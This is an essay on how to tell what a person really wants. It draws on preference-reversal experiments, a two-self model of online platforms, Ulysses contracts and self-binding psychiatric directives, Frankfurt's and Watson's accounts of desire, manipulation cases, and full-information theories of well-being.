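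Hunger during the first choice affected what people chose, although it had no bearing on how hungry they would be a week later. Among people due to get their snack when hungry, 44% chose fruit if they had just eaten lunch, compared with 22% if they had not. But people who were full both times also switched at a high rate, even though they could have predicted their later appetite from their current one. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after a last cigarette. Such people know what the craving is like, but they ask their later selves for restraint they won't show now.

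A made-up example shows how this can happen even when the person doesn't misjudge their appetite. Suppose fruit gives a benefit of 25 when eaten and 200 later, chocolate gives 100 when eaten and 100 later, and the person counts future benefits at half their value. For a snack right now, chocolate is worth 100 + 50 = 150 and fruit is worth 25 + 100 = 125, so the person chooses chocolate. For a snack next week, all the benefits are in the future and are halved, so fruit is worth 112.5 and chocolate 100, and the person chooses fruit.

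The study is good evidence that people switch, but weaker evidence that they had wanted the fruit. Asking for an apple for next week requires no immediate sacrifice and makes a good impression on the researcher, so people may ask for one without wanting it. Still, many participants thought their first answer ought to bind them, which suggests that it was at least partly sincere.

### Two selves on a platform

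Someone who saw only the second round of choices would conclude that Amsterdam's office workers want chocolate. With their two-self model of an online platform, Kleinberg and colleagues calculate how costly that kind of inference can be. Four quantities determine how a visit goes:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the forward-looking self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of spending the same time on something else.
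- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the forward-looking self wants another.
- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self and so keeps the user there for the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

The user's expected benefit from a visit, and its expected length in items, are

Benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

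In each formula, the first term covers the part of the visit that the forward-looking self wants. The second covers the items the user consumes after that, until the impulsive self gives up control. Suppose *v* = 1.5, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, and the platform makes its content steadily more moreish.

| *p* | Items per visit | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
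| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 | 0 |

As *p* rises, visits get longer and worse for the user. Once *p* passes 5/6, a visit would do more harm than good, so the forward-looking self, which decides whether to open the site, stays away. The company sees a keen user suddenly quit. Visits could grow from 10 items to 14 because *p* has risen, or because the content holds the forward-looking self's interest for longer. In the second case, with *p* at zero, the benefit would rise from 5 to 7. A company that tracks only the length of visits can't tell which has happened. Training an AI system on its users' approval in the moment raises a similar problem.

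Moreish content can also be better. When Kleinberg and colleagues assume that value rises with moreishness, the user can do best at an intermediate level of moreishness, although the longest visits still leave the user no better off.

These results depend on Kleinberg and colleagues' decision to count only the forward-looking self's preferences, so their benefit formula has no term for what the impulsive self enjoys. If the formula also counted the pleasure of the extra items, and that pleasure were worth as much as *W*, the longer visits would not make the user worse off.

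### Whether the calm self is the real one

When the choice is about videos or crisps, most people would side with the forward-looking self, but childbirth is a harder case. In *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values*, Christensen-Szalanski (1984) asked a small group of women how they weighed avoiding pain against avoiding anaesthesia. He asked about a month before the birth, at several stages of labour, and about a month after it. Beforehand and in early labour, the women tended to prefer avoiding anaesthesia. In active labour, when the pain was severe, they gave more weight to avoiding pain. A month after the birth, their preferences had shifted back towards avoiding anaesthesia.

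Hyperbolic discounting can explain the change during labour, since relief is immediate and the reasons for avoiding an anaesthetic mostly concern what comes later. But the women may also have misjudged how much it would hurt. The economist George Loewenstein argues that people in a "cold" state, such as being comfortable or full, underestimate how a "hot" state, such as pain, hunger or fear, will change what they want. In one of his experiments, which Read and van Leeuwen describe, people chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a quiz. Those who chose before trying the quiz took the chocolate much more often than those who had already become curious from the questions. In another, people who had not yet put a hand in ice-cold water greatly underestimated how much it would hurt.

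Hot states such as hunger distort judgement, and so do cold states such as fullness. *Our Estimates of Food Value Run "Hot" and "Cold"*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment in which people bid money for food they would eat later. Full people undervalued food they would eat when hungry by about as much as hungry people overvalued food they would eat when full.

A woman in labour knows what this pain is like, which she did not know a month earlier. If that is why she asks for an epidural, she resembles Fred after he has looked inside the boxes, and her calm birth plan resembles his request for box A. She gives the same answer before and after the birth, which makes two calm views against one, but she is not in pain either time, and memory may not be enough to correct for that. In *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980), the economist Thomas Schelling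 recalls someone's remark that a drug his wife had during the birth of their first child removed the memory of the pain and not the pain itself. A mother who has had such a drug would be a poor witness to what the pain was like, even if she sincerely reported that she would do it all again.

For some women, asking for an epidural during labour is consistent with having wanted to avoid one. *Women's expectations about birth, requests for pain relief in labor* reports that some first-time mothers interviewed before labour wanted to avoid an epidural but would accept one if necessary. If such a woman asks for one at the worst moment, she is following her plan. Other women revise their plans from experience. One woman interviewed for *Qualitative exploration of women's experiences of intramuscular pethidine or remifentanil patient-controlled analgesia* had been determined not to have an epidural,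 had one, and approached her next labour with an open mind because of what she had learned while in pain.

*Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (Schelling, 1982), a pair of lectures, begins with a hard case for the view that a person's calm preferences should override what they want in the moment. In a scene from an old film of *Moby Dick*, a whale has taken Captain Ahab's leg, and three sailors hold him down while the ship's blacksmith burns the stump to close the wound. Ahab begs them not to. He speaks clearly and knows what will happen to the wound if they stop. When the story resumes, he bears them no grudge.

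Schelling first thought this case was easy, because he would thank the sailors if he were Ahab. Then he began to doubt what the thanks would prove. A person can be grateful for a benefit that came from someone else's pain, and the grateful Ahab is no longer the one being burned. Schelling imagines telling him that the other leg is infected too, and asks whether he would take back his thanks for fear that the sailors would do it again. Schelling also admits to a bias that affects everyone who writes about such conflicts. He writes only when he is awake, so the self that wants to stay in bed never gets to make its case. In the end he can't judge whether saving a life is worth an hour of extreme pain, and he recognizes that he is taking a side when he backs the Ahab who wants to live.

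The philosopher Jon Elster suggested treating the self that makes plans to restrain the other as the authentic one. Typically only one self does this, while the other thinks only about the episode it is in. This test works for people who put the alarm clock across the room, since the self that wants to stay in bed doesn't plan to stop the other from setting alarms. It works less well for addiction, where the self that craves the drug can also plan against the other. According to an old story, the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge hired porters to keep him out of opium dens, and when the craving returned he hired more porters to scare off the first.

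Schelling thinks the search for a test may be misguided, because "both selves can be authentic." The question then is how to treat two conflicting wishes fairly, much as if they belonged to two people. That seems right about Ahab and about women in labour, who understand their situation and differ from their calmer selves mainly in what they feel. But it is wrong about another of Schelling's examples, a man freezing to death in the winter woods who is drowsy, no longer feeling cold, and asking to be left alone. Anyone who finds him should get him moving. He is calm, so calmness can't be what gives a preference authority. The cold has damaged his ability to grasp what is happening to him, whereas Ahab understands his situation until the iron touches him.

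### Ulysses contracts

People who expect to want the wrong thing later sometimes arrange to be overruled. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast, plug their ears with wax, and ignore his requests to be untied. Read and van Leeuwen point out that he knows exactly how his wishes will change, so he is not underestimating the effect of a hot state. Only someone with such foresight has a reason to bind themselves. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture contrasts this kind of person with one who is surprised by their own impatience each time and keeps believing that the next time will be different.

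The law generally gives little help to people who, like Ulysses, want to bind themselves in advance. Schelling observes that an American who checks into a weight-loss camp can't authorize the management to keep him there once he asks to leave, and that a promise to oneself has no legal force because one can always release oneself from it. He sees the appeal of changing this. If a patient who can't have an anaesthetic signs a request that the surgeon continue whatever she screams, Schelling expects the surgeon to honour it. But he also imagines a patient who pleads persuasively that she couldn't have known when she signed what she knows now.

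Psychiatry has gone furthest in putting the idea into practice. With a self-binding directive, a person consents in advance to involuntary treatment in a future mental health crisis. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that the person can't revoke the directive during the kind of crisis it was written for. Dutch law has provided for them since 2008, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023). They suit bipolar disorder particularly well because its severe episodes end and the person usually recovers enough to judge the result, which someone with advanced dementia will not.

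In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) report a survey of 932 people who said they had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, recruited through a British charity's mailing list. Asked whether it was a good idea for an advance plan to hold even if they disagreed with it during an episode, 77% said definitely or probably yes, 13% were neutral and 10% said no. Gergel and colleagues then analysed the written reasons of 565 respondents. Of the 463 supporters in that group, 89% wrote that illness distorts their thinking or decisions, while 13% mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment or reducing risk. One supporter, who often became suicidal, wrote that the wish to die seemed like a true desire during episodes, but that they came out of them extraordinarily grateful to be alive.

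These supporters rarely gave being calm as their reason. Most said that they lose the ability to decide during a severe episode, so their case is closer to that of the man in the snow than to Ahab's. Many also knew both states from experience. Among those who gave reasons, 62% had been in hospital for their mental health, and supporters were more likely than opponents to have been detained under mental health law (36% versus 25%).

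About half of the 65 opponents who gave reasons raised practical problems, such as a directive that no longer matched its author's views. One feared being committed forever with a controlling family nearby. Two-fifths said their thinking during an episode is still valid, and the same proportion said overruling it would violate their rights or dignity. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," one wrote. Another enjoyed being manic and got a lot done then. This person did the most damage when depressed, but expected no psychiatrist to agree to a directive covering only the depression.

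The 77% is probably too high as an estimate for everyone with the disorder. Fewer than 6% of the people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, and the question opened with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea. People in the middle of a severe episode are also unlikely to fill in a long online survey, so the results mostly show what people think of their ill selves when they are well, a difficulty Schelling noticed in his own writing.

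Someone who rightly distrusts their later self may still restrict it too much. Schelling imagines a man who arranges to pay a heavy penalty if anyone catches him smoking, then learns that he is terminally ill and may as well smoke. He now has a good reason to be released, but he designed the arrangement to resist any reason he might give. If he adds an exception for good reasons, someone will have to decide which reasons qualify, and he will be able to think of plausible ones when he craves a cigarette.

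## Wanting to have a desire

A smoker who arranges a penalty for lighting up wants cigarettes and also wants to stop wanting them. Being calm when he has the second wish isn't enough reason to favour it, since the man freezing in the woods was calm too. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed a different test, based on how people regard their own desires. On this view, a smoker who wishes his craving had no power over him really wants to quit, however often he smokes.

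### Three addicts

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, begins with first-order desires, which are desires to do or not to do something. Second-order desires, such as the party guest's wish not to want the chips, are about other desires. Frankfurt is mainly interested in one kind, the second-order volition, which is a person's wish for a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act.

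Frankfurt explains the difference with a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what their craving felt like. The doctor wants to crave the drug but doesn't want to take it, and he might sensibly put it out of his own reach before the craving starts. He has a second-order desire, because he wants to have the craving, but no second-order volition, because he doesn't want the craving to make him act. A man does have a second-order volition if he wants his desire to concentrate on his work to override his other desires and determine what he does. To want this, he must already want to concentrate.

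Frankfurt then imagines three addicts with the same physical condition, none of whom can resist the drug.

| Addict | Attitude to the craving | Frankfurt's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | Hates it and always fights it, without success | Takes the drug against his will |
| Wanton | Has no view about which of his desires should win | Lacks free will, but has no stake in the matter |
| Willing | Is delighted with it, and would revive it if it faded | Takes the drug freely, though he could not have stopped |

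Frankfurt uses "wanton" for a creature that has desires but no second-order volitions, such as an animal or a very young child. A wanton addict can be clever and may plan carefully to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants this desire to move him. The unwilling addict does consider this, and he sides with his wish to abstain. Both that wish and the craving are literally his, but because he "identifies" with the wish, it makes sense for him to complain that a force other than his own drives him to the drug.

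Asking each of the three men what he wants to want would tell them apart, though they all make the same choice.

But Frankfurt allows that a person can identify with a desire, and so form a second-order volition, capriciously and without seriously considering what is at stake. A man who leaves a film wanting to be driven by ambition has a second-order volition just as the unwilling addict does, even if he has forgotten it by the next morning.

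### What a person values

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, also thinks that people can fail to do what they really want, but he explains it without a hierarchy of desires. He distinguishes desiring something from valuing it, which means thinking it good or worthwhile. A mother bathing her screaming child feels a sudden urge to drown it. A squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Neither of them sees any value in the act, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh.

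A desire can last for years and still have nothing to do with what a person values. Watson compares two men who abstain from sex. One has decided that celibacy will give him the most fulfilling life, but he sees giving up sex as a loss. The other thinks his sexual inclinations are the devil's work and doesn't believe he is losing anything. If his desire torments him, the second man may still have a reason to satisfy it, but only to get rid of it, which a cold shower might also do.

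Watson defines a person's values as the principles and ends they would describe, in a cool moment and without self-deception, as making for a good, fulfilling and defensible life. These can differ from conscience. A man whose parents taught him never to divorce may feel guilty about divorcing long after concluding that nothing justifies staying in his marriage. He may even catch himself calling divorce wicked. Watson classes this aversion with hunger because it persists whatever the man thinks is best.

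Frankfurt and Watson agree about the unwilling addict, who presumably wants to abstain because he thinks abstaining is better. They disagree about people who are content with desires they don't rate highly. Suppose Martin believes that reading history is a better way to spend an evening than watching game shows, but he watches game shows every night and has no wish to change. On Watson's account he is failing to get what he most values, while on Frankfurt's account nothing is wrong.

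Frankfurt seems to be right about Martin. In his two lectures *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt (2005) points out that people recognize many things as valuable and quite reasonably take no interest in them. Watson could reply that valuing something involves being at least sometimes inclined to pursue it, so if Martin never feels like opening a book, he doesn't value history in the relevant sense. But that reply doesn't work if Martin occasionally feels like reading history, ignores the inclination, and is perfectly happy to have ignored it.

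### Why a higher desire should win

Watson's main objection to Frankfurt is that a second-order volition is just another desire. Adding one to a conflict of desires doesn't show why any of them should prevail. Suppose the unwilling addict comes to wish that he could stop minding his addiction. He now has a craving, a desire not to be moved by the craving, and a desire to be rid of that second desire. If the higher desire always has authority, the third one prevails until he forms a fourth. If it doesn't, Frankfurt needs another reason to favor the second.

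Frankfurt anticipated the problem in 1971 and answered that when a person commits himself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels, leaving no further question to ask. Watson finds this arbitrary, since it amounts to refusing to go on to the next level. And if the commitment gives the desire its authority, the hierarchy no longer explains that authority. People can also commit themselves directly to a course of action, and Watson thinks they usually do, asking first what is most worth doing and only then, if at all, which of their desires they would like to act on.

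Frankfurt later compared the commitment to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures several times could go on checking for ever, but at some point she decides she has the right answer. Her decision isn't arbitrary, because she expects any further check to agree. In the lecture notes *Identification*, Holton (2009) objects that this comparison doesn't fit a conflict between desires. The addict has no correct answer to find. He has to embrace one desire and outlaw the other, and Frankfurt doesn't explain what such a decision consists of. Decisions also don't guarantee harmony. Holton points out that they might go round in a circle, as Francene's preferences among three cities did.

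In a later paper, *The Faintest Passion*, Frankfurt gave up the idea that people can end their ambivalence by an act of will. He argued that they need to be wholehearted instead, which means being satisfied with the desire that moves them. By satisfaction he meant having no inclination to change, rather than having a further desire or a feeling of approval. This stops the regress, because someone who has no inclination to change doesn't need another desire approving of its absence.

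In his lectures, Frankfurt applies this view to an imagined case in which a desire to kill his beloved son comes over him from nowhere and he recoils from it wholeheartedly. He concludes that although he has the desire, he doesn't "really want" to kill his son. He also concludes that he has no reason to fire his pistol, not even a weak one defeated by stronger reasons.

That seems right about the pistol, but in other cases satisfaction is too easy to reach. Frankfurt says that people can consent to their desires "in weary resignation" as well as with approval. If the unwilling addict becomes too exhausted to resist and stops minding, then on this account he no longer really wants to abstain. His family would more likely say that the drug had beaten him. Frankfurt could answer that such a man is still restless underneath, and some are, but others stop caring.

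Wholeheartedness may also be too much to ask. *In Defense of Ambivalence*, by Feldman and Hazlett, argues that ambivalence sometimes makes a person's life go better. An emigrant might want to live in her new country and still want to live in the old one, and she might be worse off if she lost either desire. Insisting that she must really want only one of these would misdescribe her.

### Fred and Steve

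People can also be wrong about which desire is moving them. In an example from Yudkowsky, Fred, the man who wanted the diamond, has decided to murder Steve. Fred says his reason is that Steve hurts other people and has to be stopped. In fact, Fred hates Steve, and the talk of protecting others is a rationalization. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good enough reason to kill. He hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody, and his wish to be free of hatred would deepen over the years, even after he realized there are no such beings. If his hatred faded, he would disown the plan and be horrified he had ever made it.

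Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. He calls this a medium-distance extrapolation. Fred would accept it only after a lot of education and argument, but it would then seem obvious to him.

Asking Fred what he wants to want would give the wrong answer, because he thinks he is motivated by concern for Steve's victims and would be proud to act on it. Watson's account does better because it refers to what a person would say without self-deception, but someone still has to find out where Fred is deceiving himself.

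The prediction that Fred would change his mind if he stopped hating Steve proves little on its own. A father who stopped loving his daughter might stop wanting to pay for her education, but nobody would infer that he doesn't really want to pay now. It is reasonable to imagine Fred without his hatred because he already wishes to be rid of it and rejects it as a motive for killing. If he learned about his hatred and said that Steve had earned it, the same prediction would be no reason to say that he didn't want Steve dead.

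Fred's principles are a better guide to him than his anger, but a person's feelings can also be a better guide than their principles. Christman's *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* discusses the hero of Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who loves his cousin Sue while still married to his estranged wife. Jude breaks into a cold sweat at the thought of Sue leaving. But when he reflects, he remembers his marriage vows and his Christian upbringing, and tells himself that he feels only a friend's concern for a relative. Both Fred and Jude misread their own motives for the sake of a principle, but Fred would be glad to lose the desire that conflicts with his principle, whereas Jude can't admit what he most wants because of his.

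### Ann and Beth

Watson thinks people can't stand outside all their values at once, because they can reject some of them only by relying on others. That may explain why a person's values, taken as a whole, can't feel alien to that person, but it doesn't prevent someone else from replacing those values.

The philosopher Alfred Mele imagines two colleagues in a philosophy department. Ann works extremely long hours and loves it. Beth is just as talented, but after years of reflection she values many other things more than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to produce as much as Ann, but has failed to persuade her. Without telling either of them, he hires brainwashers, who give Beth the same values as Ann and remove any that compete. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and on reflection wouldn't want to change.

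Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, calls such pairs "psychological twins". Any test based only on a person's present state of mind must give the same result for both women. Beth wants to work, wants that desire to move her, feels no restlessness, and sincerely ranks philosophy above everything else, so she passes Frankfurt's tests and Watson's. But she doesn't seem to govern her own life in the way Ann does.

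Frankfurt accepts the result. In his view, people make their desires their own by identifying with them now, and "the story of how we came to be" this way doesn't matter. In a footnote to his 1971 paper, he considers a willing addict whom someone else deliberately addicted. He holds that the addict and the other person may both be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, just as two people who flick different switches for the same light may both be fully responsible for turning it on.

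Sripada observes in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* that most people on both sides of the free will debate share the intuition that a brainwashed person is unfree, but they disagree about why. Some think the reason is that the victim lacks ultimate control over what she does, and others that brainwashing damages her mental capacities. Beth is a difficult case for the second explanation. Weimer notes that a brainwasher can leave his victim's ability to reflect intact, because the implanted values become the ones by which she judges everything else.

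Wholesale reprogramming is far more extreme than everyday manipulation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* treats the two as separate subjects. Still, Beth's case helps distinguish what someone really wants now from what she wanted all along. Frankfurt may be right that philosophy is what Beth really wants now, but the dean would be wrong to say that he had helped her discover what she wanted all along. Her present enthusiasm would not be evidence for his claim, because he produced it.

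### How the desire arose

The obvious response to Beth's case is that a desire's history matters. John Christman has tried to state how in two ways. In the first, which Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, a desire is a person's own if they did not resist its development while paying attention to the process, or would not have resisted had they paid attention. The lack of resistance also must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection. This gives the right answer about Beth, who had already turned the dean down and would surely have fought his brainwashers if she had known about them.

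The view that a desire is foreign to a person if he resisted acquiring it gives the wrong answer about a boy who fights his mother over every piano lesson but loves to play at thirty. Any account that treats his love of the piano as foreign to him will also have to reject much of what ordinary parents teach their children.

Christman's later version avoids this by asking how the person would feel about the desire if they learned where it came from. A desire fails the test if the person would then feel deeply alienated from it, which for Christman means wanting to reject it, resist it and change it as far as possible, not just mildly regretting it. His example is a woman who devotes herself to revolutionary activities and then discovers that she does so only because kidnappers tortured her during a period she has since blotted out. If the discovery would make her disown her devotion, it was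 not fully hers.

The test depends on a person's attitude to the desire rather than to its history. Christman notes that a man can think his upbringing was too restrictive and still accept how he turned out. The pianist can believe that his mother was a bully and still enjoy playing. By contrast, if Watson's unhappy husband learns that his horror of divorce comes only from his parents' teaching, he may well want to be rid of it. The test seems to classify both men correctly without requiring that either chose his upbringing.

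Christman's test also doesn't require people to be able to give up their deepest commitments. According to a review of his later book *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks this is unrealistic for people whose commitments define them completely. A devout woman who has never questioned her faith, and couldn't abandon it, can pass as long as honest reflection on how she acquired it would not alienate her from it.

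But a test that depends on how people would react now works poorly for Beth. If she learns about the dean's scheme, she will judge it by the values he gave her, and may be grateful. Weimer makes this objection, and suspects that only a direct appeal to history can deal with such cases. Christman has a partial answer, because he requires that nothing distort the imagined reflection in a way that guarantees its result. He mentions drugs, torture, and an education that severely limits the chance to raise questions, and brainwashing presumably belongs on the list. But every upbringing makes some questions harder to ask than others, and a loving family can make a child as sure of its values as a cruel one can. To say when this becomes distortion, Christman needs a standard for acceptable influence that doesn't come from the person's own reaction.

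Roughly, Mele thinks a value isn't authentically a person's own if it arrived by bypassing their capacities for control over their mental life, and as a result they can't in practice shed it. These capacities include the ability to assess and revise one's principles. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities completely. A parent who explains a rule and lets a teenager argue about it does not bypass the teenager's capacities. It is less clear what to say about a four-year-old, who has little such capacity to bypass and may keep what she learns for life.

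Having acquired a desire in a good way isn't enough either. In another of Mele's cases, which Weimer recounts, an addiction specialist called Alice decides after careful reflection to make herself addicted to heroin to study the experience directly. Later she judges that the experiment is too dangerous and that she should get rid of the desire, but she can't. The desire is now as much against her will as the unwilling addict's craving, even though she acquired it by her own informed choice.

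### Whose values the "true self" reflects

Outside philosophy, people often talk about what someone wants "deep down" without asking about higher-order desires or personal history. The philosopher and psychologist Joshua Knobe has discussed Mark Pierpont, a man with homosexual desires who believed that acting on them was wrong. As the Oxford blog Practical Ethics summarizes Knobe's argument, members of the public tend to locate Pierpont's real self in his urges, while most philosophers would locate it in his deeply held values. Knobe suspected that neither rule explains how people ordinarily decide what belongs to someone's real self. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The True Self* (2011), he suggests that they judge what sort of life is worth living, so their view of Pierpont depends on what they think of homosexuality.

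Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested this idea by asking people about the behaviour of others. In their first study, participants were more likely to see a person's true self in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. The second study showed the same pattern, and participants' own values affected which behaviour they attributed to the true self. Liberals and conservatives could therefore read about the same person and disagree about that person's true self. Readers of *A Christmas Carol* do something similar when they conclude that the generous Scrooge of the last chapter is the real one, although he was a miser for most of his life.

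The tendency seems to be widespread. *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self* reports that it holds across several cultures and even among misanthropes. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, link it to the way people's moral views affect their beliefs about what someone values and whether someone has shown weakness of will. If the unwilling addict takes the drug, an observer who approves of abstaining may think he is giving in to temptation, while one who approves of the drug might think he is throwing off his inhibitions.

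De Freitas, Tobia and colleagues found that value judgements can influence even whether people think an object is still the same individual after it changes. Objects have no second-order desires, so people can't be basing these judgements on what the object wants to want. They may be relying on a general assumption that the essence of a thing is good.

These experiments are a reason to distrust anyone who says what another person really wants, especially when it matches what the speaker would recommend. Isaiah Berlin had the same worry about politicians who appeal to a citizen's "real self". But the experiments measured observers' opinions, and there can be a fact about what someone really wants even if observers are biased about it. Whether the unwilling addict hates his craving depends on him, and he can say so. Frankfurt's account has difficulties, but it is at least about the person's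 own attitudes, which an observer can ask about and can get wrong.

Asking won't always produce a single answer. The writer Noah Millman, also quoted in The Dish, thought that from Pierpont's own perspective the real Pierpont was the one in conflict. Pierpont's desires and his efforts to repress them "both come from him," he wrote, rather than the desires coming from the devil or the repression from society.

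## What a person would want with full information

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes a traveller, Lonnie, who falls ill in a foreign country and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't wish to be rid of the craving and nobody planted it in him, so it passes both Frankfurt's test and Christman's. But he is dehydrated, though he can't tell from how he feels, and milk will upset his stomach further. Railton holds that clear fluids are good for Lonnie, even though he would find them distasteful, because he would want himself to want them if he knew what was wrong with him.

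Other philosophers and economists have similarly defined what is good for a person, or what the person really prefers, as what an idealized version of that person would want. They disagree about what improvements the idealized version should include.

### Five ways to improve a person

An early version appears in Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* (1907), first published in 1874. It defines something as desirable to the degree that a person would desire it if they thought they could get it by their own action and had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what having it would be like. Knowing the facts is therefore not enough, since a student who can recite a surgeon's working hours may have no idea how she would feel at the end of a night shift. Sidgwick did not accept this view in the end, but later theorists built on it.

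*Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, by the economist Harsanyi, distinguishes a person's actual preferences, which show in their choices and words, from their informed preferences, which they would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. His earlier work called these "manifest" and "true" preferences, and true preferences also required careful reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and wants medicine B, which won't work on it, but his informed preference is for medicine A.

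Harsanyi treats addiction the same way. If an addict decides after careful reflection that he would be better off without the drug, and shows that he is serious by, say, seeking medical help, his informed preference is to quit, even if he gives in nearly every time he feels the urge. If he reflects just as carefully and decides to carry on, his informed preference is to keep using the drug. But information alone doesn't rule out every preference Harsanyi wants to exclude. A man may know all about germs and still wash his hands dozens of times a day, and another may know all about music and still have talked himself into admiring a fashionable composer. Harsanyi calls such compulsions and self-deceived tastes "spurious" and uses a separate rule to exclude them.

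In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt tested desires by a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, and a desire is rational if it survives. Brandt was drawing on the psychology of conditioning. Suppose a man hates parties because his classmates mocked him at one when he was twelve. If he keeps reminding himself how his neighbour's party differs from that one, his dislike may fade, and if it would fade, it was irrational. Nobody has to tell him that parties are good. But Brandt, as quoted in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, counts a desire as irrational only to the extent that this treatment "would actually diminish it". If the man's dislike is too deep for any reminder to shift, it passes the test, even though it has the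 same origin.

Railton gives the imagined person more than Brandt does. He imagines Lonnie with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete knowledge of his own body, mind, history and circumstances, and faultless reasoning about means to ends, and calls this version of him Lonnie-Plus. For Railton, what is good for Lonnie is whatever Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want, or to pursue, if he were in Lonnie's actual condition.

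Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition has the widest scope, because it concerns what a person should want in general, and not only what would benefit them. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an online explanation of the theory, lists three directions in which to extend a person's present way of deciding:

- **More knowledge.** Someone asks a friend to fetch orange juice from the refrigerator. The friend finds none and brings lemonade, because that is what the person would have asked for if they had known.
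- **More arguments considered.** A man who wants revenge on the Capulet family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations over time.
- **More self-knowledge, and to some degree more self-control.** A woman believes that she wants to outlaw green shoes out of the goodness of her heart. If she could read a printout of her own emotions, she would find a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear them, and she would change her mind.

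All five theories favour box B for Fred, who wanted the diamond. They can disagree about someone who already knows what the outcome will be like. When Fred plans to murder Steve, he may foresee Steve's death accurately and still want it, so Sidgwick's definition may leave his wish unchanged. With complete knowledge of his own mind, he would see the hatred behind the wish. Railton includes such knowledge, and Yudkowsky moves towards it. Savage knew every prize and every probability when Allais questioned him at lunch. Extrapolated volition has the clearest grounds for preferring Savage's later answer, because it explicitly gives a person more arguments to consider. This holds only if still more arguments would not have led him to return to his first answer.

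### Why Railton's ideal self gives advice

Railton defines what is good for Lonnie by what Lonnie-Plus would want if he were back in Lonnie's place, knowing as little as Lonnie does. A simpler definition would count whatever Lonnie-Plus wants for himself as good for Lonnie, but it fails when Lonnie needs a doctor because he doesn't know what is wrong with him. Lonnie-Plus already knows everything about his condition, so he has no wish to see a doctor, and the simpler definition implies that seeing one would do Lonnie no good. On Railton's definition it could do him good, because Lonnie-Plus might want a doctor very much if he were back in Lonnie's place.

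In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) points out that this change creates a difficulty, because the adviser needs some standard for deciding what to recommend. If a man's informed self wanted leisure for himself and hard work for the actual man, the sensible conclusion would be that the informed self was perverse. Railton could require the adviser to be benevolent, but being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone, which is what Railton set out to define.

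Railton has a partial answer, since Lonnie-Plus has to imagine being Lonnie, and few people would wish misery on themselves. But self-interest doesn't determine which values the informed self should have. Shemmer imagines an informed self who has converted to a religion when the evidence permitted conversion but did not require it. This informed self wants his uninformed self to convert too, but the uninformed self could reasonably refuse.

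### Whether anyone could know enough

To give good advice, the informed self has to know what each option would be like, but having some experiences rules out others. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) recalls an argument he made in 1994 about first kisses. To find out what every possible first kiss would be like, a woman's informed self would have to try them one after another, but after one kiss, the next would no longer be her first. Wiping her memory each time would solve that problem, but then she couldn't compare the kisses. If she got all the memories back at the end, she could compare them, but she would then remember a thousand first kisses, and it isn't obvious why her ranking should matter to a woman who has had none.

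Connie Rosati made a related argument about whole lives, which Norlin (1995) summarizes in a review. Someone who chooses between paying close attention to other people's feelings all her life and staying indifferent to them is also choosing which of her own sensitivities to develop and which to stifle. Choosing liquorice ice cream over peach, by contrast, doesn't change a person's tastes. Normally a person has to be sensitive to appreciate the attentive life and insensitive to appreciate the indifferent one. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to change her character to suit each life, and would have no settled character of her own from which to prefer either.

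Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He also points out that a theory could require less, for example by counting a person as fully informed once she knows everything she is capable of knowing. That reply seems good enough for most requests. Lonnie, for example, can choose between milk and water without sampling every life open to him. The reply is less helpful to someone deciding whether to have children, because the person who could appreciate being a parent may exist only after the decision.

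Railton hoped to reach the fully informed self through a series of small changes in belief. People can often say how a desire would change if a single belief did, and many such changes might add up to full information. He admitted that this depends on the large assumption that the order of the changes makes no difference. The example of the first kisses suggests that the order can matter, and if so, one person may have several informed selves who disagree.

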